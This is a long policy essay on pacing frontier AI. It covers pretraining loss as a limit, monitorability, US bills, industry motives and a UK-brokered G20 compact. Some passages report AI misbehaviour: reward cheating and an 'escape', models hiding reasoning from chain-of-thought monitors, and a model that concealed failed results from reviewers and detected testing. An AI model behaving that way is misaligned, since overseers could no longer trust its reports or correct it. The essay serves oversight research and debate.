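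The way a lab divides text into tokens also changes the score. Suppose two models predict a file equally well, each with a total loss of 810. If one divides the file into 1,000 tokens, its average loss is 0.81. If the other uses longer tokens and needs only 900, its average is 0.90, which makes it look much worse. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the chart may not correct for this. Evaluators can correct for it by dividing the total loss by the number of characters in the file, which is the same for every model.

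Pachocki also cautions that a score does not translate into success at particular tasks. On a test of ten questions with two possible answers each, one model might assign the right answer a probability of 51% every time, while another assigns it 99% on eight questions and 40% on the other two. If each model chooses the answer with the higher probability, the first gets every question right and the second gets two wrong. Yet the first has the worse loss, at 0.67 against 0.19. Veličković (2026), of Google DeepMind, warns for similar reasons that researchers should not blindly trust perplexity when choosing between models.

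There is still some hope of linking perplexity to performance on tasks. Ramapuram and Krajewski (2025) found formulas that predict a model's accuracy on tests directly from how its developers trained it, and checked them on models with up to 17 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Frontier models are far larger, however, and the formulas don't extend to tasks as different from ordinary test questions as solving an open problem in mathematics.

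Nobody knows the floor, which is the lowest loss any model could reach. Part of any text is unpredictable, such as a random password or a programmer's choice of variable name, so even an ideal predictor would have some loss. If the floor for OpenAI's code is 0.60, going from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half of the avoidable loss. If the floor is 0.30, the same step removes only about a sixth. Labs that agreed on a limit of 0.68 would not know which of these improvements they were permitting.

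The loss doesn't measure what a model gains after pretraining, and this caveat has caused most of the argument. Pachocki proposes limits based on loss "and other measurements", not on perplexity alone.

### METR's analysis of the acceleration

Two days after OpenAI published its scores, METR analysed them in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). The researchers plotted the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5 against their release dates and fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Up to then the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. Since then it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. This result does not depend on OpenAI's newest internal model, which the researchers left out of the fit.

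At the recent rate, a lab whose best model scored 0.76 would reach Pachocki's range of 0.68 to 0.70 in about five or six months, compared with around three years at the old rate. The acceleration is surprising because standard scaling laws, which relate loss to computing power, suggest that each further reduction should be harder than the last.

However, the steep line covers only about nine months of releases, so a few unusual models could change its slope substantially. The researchers also fitted the location of the break to the data, which tends to produce a sharp turn even where the real change was gradual.

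Release dates are an imperfect guide to progress in pretraining, too. GPT-4o and the later o1 have almost the same loss, which suggests that OpenAI built them on the same or very similar pretrained models. A company that keeps reusing one pretrained model will show no progress on this chart, even if its researchers have learned to train a better one. GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, had a clearly lower loss than GPT-4o, but OpenAI's next releases went back to a higher loss. Some of the flat stretch therefore reflects what OpenAI chose to release. This makes the sevenfold figure weaker evidence of how much research has sped up, though the recent drop in loss is still real.

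Mowshowitz points out that the loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. OpenAI's models improved enormously in that time, mostly through training after pretraining and learning to reason at length before answering. The loss therefore barely reflected the most important change in AI during those years. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress on most of its measures sped up around the time reasoning models appeared.

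### Anthropic's reply

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, thanked OpenAI for its data and remarked that this was more than Anthropic had shared. Mowshowitz called on Anthropic to publish its own scores or explain why it thought the measure was poor. Anthropic did both on 4 December, when Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer and one of its founders, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which includes the company's loss curve and gives three drawbacks of using loss as a limit.

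He calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But each company measures loss on its own code, so a loss of 0.8 at Anthropic does not mean the same as 0.8 at OpenAI. Outsiders can compare only how steeply the two companies' loss curves fall.

Kaplan's main objection is that loss ignores reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) sets out his evidence, which compares loss with Anthropic's index of overall capability. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the index. The contrast is larger among OpenAI's models:

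| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

If the labs had agreed in 2024 to stop at a loss of 0.88, they would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable by 12 points.

The table shows that loss is a poor way to rank finished models, but a loss limit could still slow progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated by how much. He used loss and release date to predict the scores of 19 downloadable reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best downloadable models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52% of the progress would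 have continued with loss held constant (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%).

If this carried over to the frontier labs, a cap on loss would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov notes that this might even be the right amount of slowing. He also doubts that it would carry over exactly, and the most likely error is to overstate the cap's effect. The models in his sample came from companies that were free to improve their pretraining. Under a cap, the same companies would move their best researchers and most of their computing power to the stages without a limit, and those stages would probably improve faster than before.

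His data are also relevant to Ord's worry about code. He measured loss on web text, code and a mixture of other material, correcting for how each model divides text. The three sets of scores agreed closely, and his result was nearly the same whichever set he used. This suggests that code is a reasonable test, although he measured other companies' models.

### How a lab could cheat

Kaplan also objects that a lab could change its score through the way it arranges training or formats the test. A loss limit would give companies a reason to make their models look worse than they are, which is much easier than making them look better, as companies normally try to do. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any token containing that letter, so a single Z in the test makes its perplexity infinite, however capable it is at everything else.

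An auditor would spot anything so crude. A lab could more plausibly leave most code out of pretraining, test the model, and then teach it to program in the next stage. The lab could honestly say that its pretrained model had stayed under the limit. A rule could count all large-scale training on text as pretraining, whatever the lab calls it. But a regulator would then have to examine each lab's methods, and the measure would be much less simple.

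### Two routes to models that are harder to monitor

Kaplan's remaining objection is that labs barred from improving pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he warns "may be a more dangerous path". Reinforcement learning can teach a model to cheat, and OpenAI's September escape showed that penalties do not always prevent this. A cap that pushed labs toward more reinforcement learning could make models less trustworthy without making them much less capable.

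But pretraining has its own danger. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), an OpenAI paper that Pachocki helped to supervise, Wang, Low and colleagues report that models with lower perplexity can reason better without writing anything down. Monitors cannot see that reasoning if they rely on the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before acting. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) gathers further evidence for this link and asks every frontier lab to publish how long a task its models can do without written reasoning, as OpenAI has done.

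Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can also make models better at controlling what they write in their reasoning, so a model might be able to hide something by leaving it out. Even a little training can produce some of this control. In an experiment listed in METR's *Notes*, researchers trained four models briefly to follow instructions about their written reasoning, and their average success rate on unfamiliar tasks rose from 2.9% to 8.8%, which is still low.

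Kaplan is therefore right that a loss limit would encourage a risky kind of training, but lowering loss also makes models harder to supervise. This is a better argument for OpenAI's measure than the claim that loss tracks intelligence, because Altman and Brockman want the first threshold to depend on monitorability, and loss appears to predict one part of it. Wang and colleagues call their measures imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, so the relationship needs more testing before anyone bases a limit on it.

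### Would several measures work better?

Kaplan would combine measures of a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He has offered to work with OpenAI and other labs on shared measures and to exchange data.

How the labs combined the measures would matter as much as which ones they chose. If they set a loss limit of 0.88 and a limit of 145 on Anthropic's capability index, a rule that demanded better safeguards when a model crossed either limit would catch both GPT-4.5 and o3. A rule that required a model to cross both limits would catch neither. The either-or rule would be much harder to cheat, because hiding capability from one test would not be enough. It would also raise more false alarms, which a lab can tolerate if an alarm leads to further testing, but not if it automatically means abandoning a training run.

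Adding more measures helps less if they share the same faults. *General capability and capabilities generally* argues that none of the usual measures has a natural scale, much as a rise in IQ from 115 to 130 is not really the same gain in intelligence as one from 85 to 100. It suggests that a common flaw in measurement might explain why growth in both capability indices and METR's time horizons sped up in 2024. The choice of tests can also change whether progress appears to accelerate. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML, a benchmark that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

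Loss is useful here because it behaves so differently from the other measures. It barely moved while the indices sped up in 2024, and it has fallen quickly since early 2026. Loss, benchmarks and time horizons have all improved rapidly this year, so a quirk in any one of them is a much less likely explanation.

Research speed-up is the measure closest to what worries Kaplan, who says labs must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. It is also the least precise. METR's range for Anthropic was so wide that if the limit had been a doubling of speed, nobody could have said confidently whether the company had crossed it.

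It would therefore be better to use several measures than perplexity alone, with loss as an early warning. When a model's loss fell below an agreed level during pretraining, the lab would have to run the slower tests of capability and monitoring, and only those tests would decide whether it could continue. A lab that hid its loss would avoid the warning but still face the other tests before using or releasing the model. Labs could choose the level using the figures that draganover wants them to publish. If models with a loss below 0.72, for example, could do an hour's worth of human work without writing down any reasoning, that would be a much better reason to set the warning there than a guess about transformative abilities.

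The labs would also need a common test. The Rupture Brief notes that Kaplan's post mentions evaluators embedded in the labs, while OpenAI's two essays mention no outside checks. Embedded evaluators could measure the loss per character of both companies' pretrained models on the same unpublished text, using new text for each test so that nobody could prepare for it.

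## The response in Washington and the charge of self-interest

A waiting period or a limit on perplexity will bind every lab only if Washington requires it or all the labs agree to it. A federal law needs a majority in the House of Representatives, usually 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, and the president's signature. Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. The president can also act without Congress, by pressing companies for promises or by directing federal agencies. By early December, President Trump had acted without Congress several times, and Congress had passed no such law.

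### Trump's statements and the task force

On 14 September, two days after Amodei's first essay, Trump called fears that AI will destroy humanity a "hoax". *Trump Slams Anthropic CEO Who Sounded Alarm About AI Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that he also attacked Amodei for sounding the alarm. In *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate*, Hallas (2026) thought Trump was setting himself up for war with industry leaders and Congress. The war with industry didn't come, and fifteen days later Amodei and five other executives signed the White House accord on safety controls.

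On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force' on AI* (2026), the groups it will consult include consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure, as well as AI companies. Within two weeks the task force had told the labs to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). Its 120-day period ends in February.

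Trump's tone softened further in November. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed...* (2026) quotes him saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they do not leave the US far behind China. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (2026).

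Those two remarks are compatible if Trump accepts controls that companies adopt under White House pressure and rejects a strict law. The task force has worked this way so far, setting a 31 December deadline for frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Clayton chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term, and the plan closely resembles how public companies check their accounts.

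The dates make the September accord more concrete, because people can now see whether a company misses one. But the accord itself created no legal duties, and a later president could abandon the whole arrangement.

Trump's adviser David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, came closest to giving an official answer to Amodei's second essay. He rejected the plan as regulatory capture, meaning rules that an industry or its largest firms shape to their own advantage. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), in the conservative magazine National Review, described "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". That fits Sacks's reply, but it fits Congress less well, because members of both parties there were already working on similar ideas.

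### The Senate talks

The main talks before the election were in the Senate Commerce Committee, between its Republican chair, Ted Cruz of Texas, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota. By mid-September negotiators were discussing a legal "duty of care" to take reasonable steps to prevent catastrophic harm. The commerce secretary could ask a company to prove it was meeting this duty, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), a Reuters report. The draft would also have let the government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

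A Republican-controlled committee was discussing a power to block models eleven weeks before Amodei asked for one in his outline. OpenAI was the most supportive of the talks, while Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups feared that the result would let the industry police itself, according to Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*. House Speaker Mike Johnson played down his own role and spoke of a "partnership" with AI companies.

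The talks had stalled by 29 September, the day the executives signed the accord. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, quote Cruz as saying "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill". He said he was frustrated that the committee could now vote on it only in the lame-duck session, between the November election and the start of the new Congress.

On 7 October Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, published a framework of six principles for AI law. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) emphasises the role it gives to federal testing. The framework has mattered more since the election, because Democrats will take control of both chambers in January 2027 and Cantwell is in line to chair the committee. Parks (2026), in *Dario Amodei renews call for AI guardrails with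 second public essay*, expects the argument over legislation to reach a decisive point in that Congress.

### The demands of 25 November

Some senators do not want to wait until January. After Axios reported that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees considered their strongest models unsafe to release, four senators called for immediate action, as Mills (2026) recounts in *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter*:

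- Mark Kelly of Arizona wanted safeguards and "independent examiners in these companies, now".
- Brian Schatz of Hawaii called it "absolutely indefensible" to put the matter off until next year.
- Chris Van Hollen of Maryland said that Congress must step up.
- Bernie Sanders of Vermont, an independent who sits with the Democrats, called for a pause in advanced AI development.

Kelly's examiners are similar to Amodei's embedded evaluators. Sanders's pause goes well beyond anything Amodei or Altman wants. The difference could cause trouble next year, because a party whose members agree that action is urgent can still split over whether to supervise the labs or stop them.

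Schatz has a good point about timing, but the current Congress ends on 3 January. It would have to agree in a few weeks on questions that Cruz and Klobuchar could not settle in the autumn, and Trump would have to sign the result. An emergency law with only a few provisions, such as reporting incidents and giving evaluators access, might be possible, but a full licensing system almost certainly isn't.

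### Bills that match the executives' requests

Members of Congress had proposed several relevant bills by early December. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, House members presented a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act addresses the July staff letter more directly. It would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing unit, to track how far AI systems can develop their own successors (Office of Rep. Whitesides).

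The three most ambitious bills would all create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act, as revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats; Celeste Maloy, Republican | Adam Schiff, Democrat | Lori Trahan, Democrat |
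| Stage | Discussion draft | Introduced 3 December | Revised bill |
| Who tests the models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Main control | Government safety standards; power to block release | Approval before every release | Power to block, but no binding federal safety standards |
| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

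The SAFE AI Act is the closest of the three to Amodei's outline and the only one that deals directly with the pace of development. Under it, CAISI could require companies to state and obey limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the resources used to build them. CAISI could also require a specified level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

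A regulator might be able to use those powers to impose Amodei's waiting period, though the bill does not appear to name one. None of the three bills sets OpenAI's proposed limit on how far AI may exceed people. The closest is the SAFE AI Act's limit on how fast capabilities may grow, which sets no ceiling. The draft also refers to companies specifying the limits, so its strength depends heavily on whether CAISI can reject a limit that is too loose.

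The sponsors published their outline on 19 November, eleven days before Amodei's second essay, so they did not take their plan from it. Beyer said they were still seeking advice on the bill's text. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs argued for the bill on her office's website, saying that "no industry gets to police itself".

Timing is the draft's biggest weakness. The commerce secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If METR's time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would be 32 times as long by then. The main rules of a law signed in March 2027 would take effect in September 2028 and apply to models far more capable than those lawmakers had in mind.

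The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor, and Jay Obernolte, the Republican who co-led the original FRONTIER Act, has not formally signed on to the revised version. Democrats will control which bills get hearings and votes, but a strong bill will still need either Trump's consent or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

### Sacks's argument about fixed costs

Sacks argues that testing and auditing are fixed costs that big labs can absorb, especially when they sell a single family of models. In a post that VandeHei and Allen quote, he wrote that the same requirements do "not work at all for the long tail of small custom models" that businesses are adopting.

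An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose that testing and auditing one model costs $2 million. A lab that spends $10 billion a year and produces five models pays $10 million, or 0.1% of its budget. A small firm earns $30 million a year by building 200 custom models for hospitals and banks at $150,000 each. If the law required the same testing and auditing for each of its models, the firm would have to spend $400 million and would close.

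Amodei's rules would cover only companies at or near the frontier, as Parekh notes, whereas Sacks's argument would be decisive against a rule that covered every model. Anthropic's June framework has a threshold of 10²⁵ operations in training, along with high thresholds for revenue or research spending. By a standard estimate, training takes about six operations per parameter per token of text. A custom model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens, would need about 5 × 10²¹ operations, or about 1/2,000 of the threshold.

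Existing drafts make similar distinctions, which suggests that Congress can write rules that leave out the firms Sacks is worried about. The original FRONTIER Act set different requirements for developers of different sizes and focused on the largest, according to Congressman Jay Obernolte's office. An earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act, covered only frontier developers with revenue above $50 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

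A business that customises a very large downloadable model is a harder case. If the rule counted the computing power someone else used to train the original, the customised version would exceed the threshold from the start. A revenue test would protect a small business, but it would also exempt a small group that removed a powerful model's safeguards and published the result.

VandeHei and Allen raise that danger in answer to Sacks. Safety advocates have long warned about smaller models, especially ones that people can download and alter until few guardrails remain. This reply conflicts with the first one because confining the law to frontier models protects small developers but leaves some dangerous models outside it, and extending the law to those models brings back the costs that Sacks describes.

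One possible solution is to require whoever trains the original model to test, before publishing the weights, what the model can do after someone removes its safeguards. That developer would pay for the testing once, however many businesses later adapted the model. The rule would cover most of the models that small developers release, but not a dangerous model that a small group trained from scratch.

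Sacks's argument is stronger for a new company that wants to compete at the frontier. If the newcomer spends $1 billion a year and also produces five models, the $10 million for testing is 1% of its budget. That is ten times the established lab's share, but probably not enough to keep the newcomer out. If the law also required security strong enough to stop a foreign intelligence service, and this brought the total to $200 million, the newcomer would pay 20% of its budget and the established lab 2%. Congress could reduce the gap by charging for tests in proportion to revenue, but it could not easily do the same for locks, guards and secure computers.

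In September Sacks had also suggested that a researcher's resignation from Anthropic, which had set off the new push for reform, was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). Even if it was, one resignation cannot account for much of the concern. More than a thousand employees of competing companies had already signed the July letter, and METR's investigators had documented the attack on Hugging Face from OpenAI's own records.

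### Anthropic's leaked draft

The best evidence for the charge of self-interest is a draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers in October and Politico published on the 16th. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it read as if the company had put its business interests ahead of its stated concerns.

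The draft required outside evaluators to assess frontier labs but let them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI warned that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define what made a model safe.

To stop a dangerous model under the draft, the department would have had to persuade a federal court, which would have decided every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. The court would have had to weigh the harm a blocking order might do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to weigh the harm of not blocking the model. The draft would also have overridden state laws on frontier AI, and it was meant to prevent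 state courts and legislatures from suspending a model over catastrophic risks.

Anthropic's October draft proposed auditors with no licence and no official standard to follow. This is awkward for the company because in September it had joined the critics of the Senate talks, on the grounds that the talks might let the industry police itself.

Hashim also says the draft has good provisions on security, escapes from containment and automated AI research. He suggests that Anthropic was protecting itself against a capricious executive branch that had already targeted it. Such a company has a respectable reason to want a judge to check the Commerce Department's power over it. But that does not explain why auditors should be able to certify themselves.

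After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. Six weeks after the leak, Amodei asked in his outline for licensed testers, government power to block training, and a federal law that would mostly leave stricter state laws in place. The company may have changed its mind, or it may ask for more in public than it wants in private. Its lobbying on the SAFE AI Act in 2027 will be a much better guide to its position than either text.

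Audits under the leaked draft could have been very cheap, which fits poorly with Sacks's claim that Anthropic wants expensive rules that small firms cannot afford. The draft fits much better with the worry of Westover, of the AI Futures Project, that regulators will give the large labs a stamp of approval and let them continue as before.

### Who should set the pace

Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics at George Washington University, accepts that Amodei is sincere. But he argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) that the head of a leading AI company should not set the industry's pace, even if he has a conscience. Karpf wrote in September that all of Amodei's proposals benefited Anthropic and that the company could revise any that got in its way.

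The October draft, which Karpf had not seen, looks much like the revision he predicted. The November training delay is evidence against the charge of self-interest, because it put Anthropic at a disadvantage to its rivals. Karpf's claim that Amodei wanted to trust the industry to regulate itself is out of date, because Amodei's newer outline would let the government overrule a lab.

Amodei can also reply that elected officials would set the pace under his plan. Mills reports that he argued in a separate dispute in November that legitimate democratic processes must govern AI. Executives have to be able to propose laws, and the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act have shown that Congress can write its own. Their bill would put government evaluators inside the labs and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. A company choosing rules purely for its own comfort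 would be unlikely to ask for those provisions.

Karpf's practical worry would apply even if Congress wrote the law alone. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. He expects that an evaluator with the same skills who earns a fifth of that, or $80,000, would eventually apply for a job at Anthropic. If Anthropic's investors provide a matching salary, the evaluator depends on them. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose books the accounting firm approved before its collapse in 2001. Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work in 2000.

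An AI law could also include rules like those for auditors and bank examiners. After Enron, Congress barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit and created a public board to inspect the auditors. Federal law makes senior bank examiners wait a year after they leave before taking a job at a bank they supervised. A long ban on joining the labs, though, would make it even harder to recruit regulators who could earn several times as much there.

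Karpf prefers to start with the government's existing powers. He cites Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who thinks the agency could do far more to hold AI companies responsible for the harm their products cause. Relying on those powers would avoid letting the industry draft its own rules. But the agency mostly acts after a company has deceived or harmed consumers, so it would have trouble stopping a training run that had not yet hurt anybody.

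### What the companies may gain

Experts, analysts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press in September that Anthropic and OpenAI appeared to be seeking public favour and the chance to set the terms of their own safety measures while the market remained unregulated, according to PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026).

Calling for a slower pace is popular. In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly. An executive who worries about AI in public therefore agrees with most customers and voters. However, the question was about speed, so the result does not show that the same majority would support a particular bill or trust a company to write it.

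A joint slowdown could also save the labs money, because each spends heavily on its next model partly in response to its rivals' spending. The subscribers who sued in September fear such an arrangement, in which customers would pay the same and wait longer for improvements.

In September, Karpf remarked that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Anthropic's share offering raised $81 billion, at $83 a share, and trading began on 19 November. The price dipped below $83 the following week. On 30 November, the day of Amodei's second essay, it rose about 8% in early trading, to $98.85, according to a Reuters report that Parekh relays.

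The price rise is weak evidence of Amodei's motives. By these figures, the shares had closed at about $91.50 on the previous trading day, so they had already risen more than 10% from their low before the essay appeared. They had traded for only six days, and new shares often move sharply. Some investors may have expected regulation to protect Anthropic, while others may have been relieved that the training delay was only six weeks. To estimate the essay's effect, an analyst would at least have to compare the rise with how other AI shares moved that day.

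Even if the essay did raise the share price, Amodei could have published it for other reasons. A law requiring smoke alarms in every home may save lives even though the companies that make them profit from it. The share offering gave Amodei a financial reason to protect Anthropic's reputation, but that doesn't establish whether he would have written the same essay without one.

Actions that cost a company money are better evidence. Anthropic delayed a training run, held back new models and moved more than 100 people to safety work. OpenAI abandoned a training run in September. These steps are hard to explain as publicity alone, although the AI Futures estimate of two or three days suggests that Anthropic's delay sets its research back only slightly. The leaked draft counts against Anthropic because the company wrote it for lawmakers and did not expect the public to read it.

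Neither kind of evidence settles whether Congress should pass the law. If mandatory testing would prevent a disaster, it would do so whatever Amodei's reasons for asking for it. Motive matters more for details that outsiders cannot easily judge, such as who may certify an auditor or how much a new rule would cost a competitor, so Congress should be most suspicious of the companies' advice there.

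### The lawsuit over the executives' warnings

The warnings have also created a legal risk for the companies. On 12 November, nonprofit groups including Public Citizen filed suit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. The groups want a court to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own statements that the technology could threaten humanity.

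Several of the companies are now being sued both for allegedly agreeing to slow AI development and for refusing to stop it. A chief executive who cared only about the share price would therefore have a good reason to say less about extinction, though the companies' lawyers may have judged the legal risk small.

The nonprofits face two large obstacles. First, California's Unfair Competition Law lets a court order a business to end an unfair practice, but since 2004 a private plaintiff has had to show that it lost money or property. The state's Supreme Court eased this requirement for organisations in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), ruling that staff time diverted to fight the practice can count as a loss. Second, the plaintiffs would have to persuade a judge that building a frontier model is itself unfair, and that a court should halt an industry Congress has chosen not to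 regulate.

The executives' statements help the plaintiffs with the first of those arguments, because the companies can hardly call the danger imaginary. But the companies can point out that Amodei and Altman both believe careful development is better than stopping. If the case survives the early motions, the plaintiffs could demand internal documents, which might show what the companies' leaders say privately about the risks and regulation.

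## Britain's proposed compact and the question of China

A US law would not bind Chinese developers, so a slowdown that covers everyone needs an international agreement. Britain offered to broker one on the day the two essays appeared. Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July, told a committee of MPs on 30 November that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point", where AI could improve itself in ways that people might not understand or control.

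Burnham wants the G20, a group of large economies that includes the US and China, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency in 2027. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office listed four guardrails for it:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
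3. Independent experts can check whether developers are managing those risks.
4. AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Burnham told the committee that the independent experts might work inside the labs, according to a transcript that the MP Liam Byrne (2026) published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. That would make the third guardrail similar to Amodei's embedded evaluators. Byrne asked whether the labs would accept such principles, given that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's evidence. Burnham replied that people in the labs had told him that governments needed to intervene.

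Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind shared Burnham's statement and supported human oversight and safety standards that adapt as AI develops, according to 凤凰网's *AI或逼近自我进化临界点，英国首相划出红线，谷歌DeepMind CEO表态支持* (2026). He said he looked forward to working with governments on the right balance between AI's benefits and risks. A lab could easily endorse this statement, because none of the four guardrails limits how fast AI may advance or how capable it may become.

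### The assessment behind Burnham's warning

Burnham was drawing on a four-page letter that the AI Security Institute (2026), the government's testing body, had sent him the day before. The institute is "highly uncertain" but thinks AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* that the institute's directors know of no way to guarantee that a model will always do what its developers want.

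If that is right, no lab can fully meet the first guardrail today, and a government that enforced it literally would have to stop frontier development. Burnham plainly doesn't intend that. He probably means people must be able to notice faults and intervene in time, a weaker requirement that evaluators could test.

The letter cites the companies' figures on how much of their research AI now does. Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI valued its research agents' use in September at about twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares. The figures measure different things, since an expensive agent may contribute little to the research, but both suggest that people are doing a shrinking part of the work.

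The institute had also tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The model hid failed results from reviewers, and in 85% of runs it suspected it was being tested. When Astra reviewed transcripts with known safety violations, it missed the violations in 19% of cases, and in 51% when it could also read the chain of thought. The written reasoning may have made the violations sound justified, and a lab that relies on AI models to monitor other models would need to find out whether it did.

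Burnham also argued for urgency by telling the committee that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, and that a recent attack had forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline. Most such attacks involve criminals misusing AI that works as they intend, so they are evidence for the fourth guardrail more than for the first. They may still help Burnham politically, because voters notice disruption to benefits services.

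### What the G20 and the UN can offer

Burnham first proposed a global agreement in September, presenting Britain as an "honest broker" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before G20 leaders meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Britain takes over the presidency from the US at that meeting, and the leaders' summit in Manchester follows in November 2027.

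If METR's trend holds, AI time horizons will be about ten times as long by then. Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait for the summit, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Barker thinks Burnham's timetable could change dramatically (*What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, 2026).

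The G20 works by consensus and its declarations are not legally binding, so either the US or China could weaken the text, or sign it and do nothing. The Greek news site Enikos reported on 4 December that Politico also sees American reservations, China's ambitions, pressure from technology companies and the tight timetable as obstacles. Enikos's headline referred to a "coalition of the willing". Such a coalition could share testing methods and incident reports, but it could not slow the development of frontier AI without the US, where nearly all the leading labs are.

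Britain has brought the US and China together before. At Bletchley Park in 2023, both signed a declaration that AI could cause catastrophic harm. At the Paris summit in 2025, China signed the joint statement, but the US and Britain declined. Declarations are useful mainly if they lead to something countries can check, and the standards Burnham has promised are the part of his plan most likely to do that.

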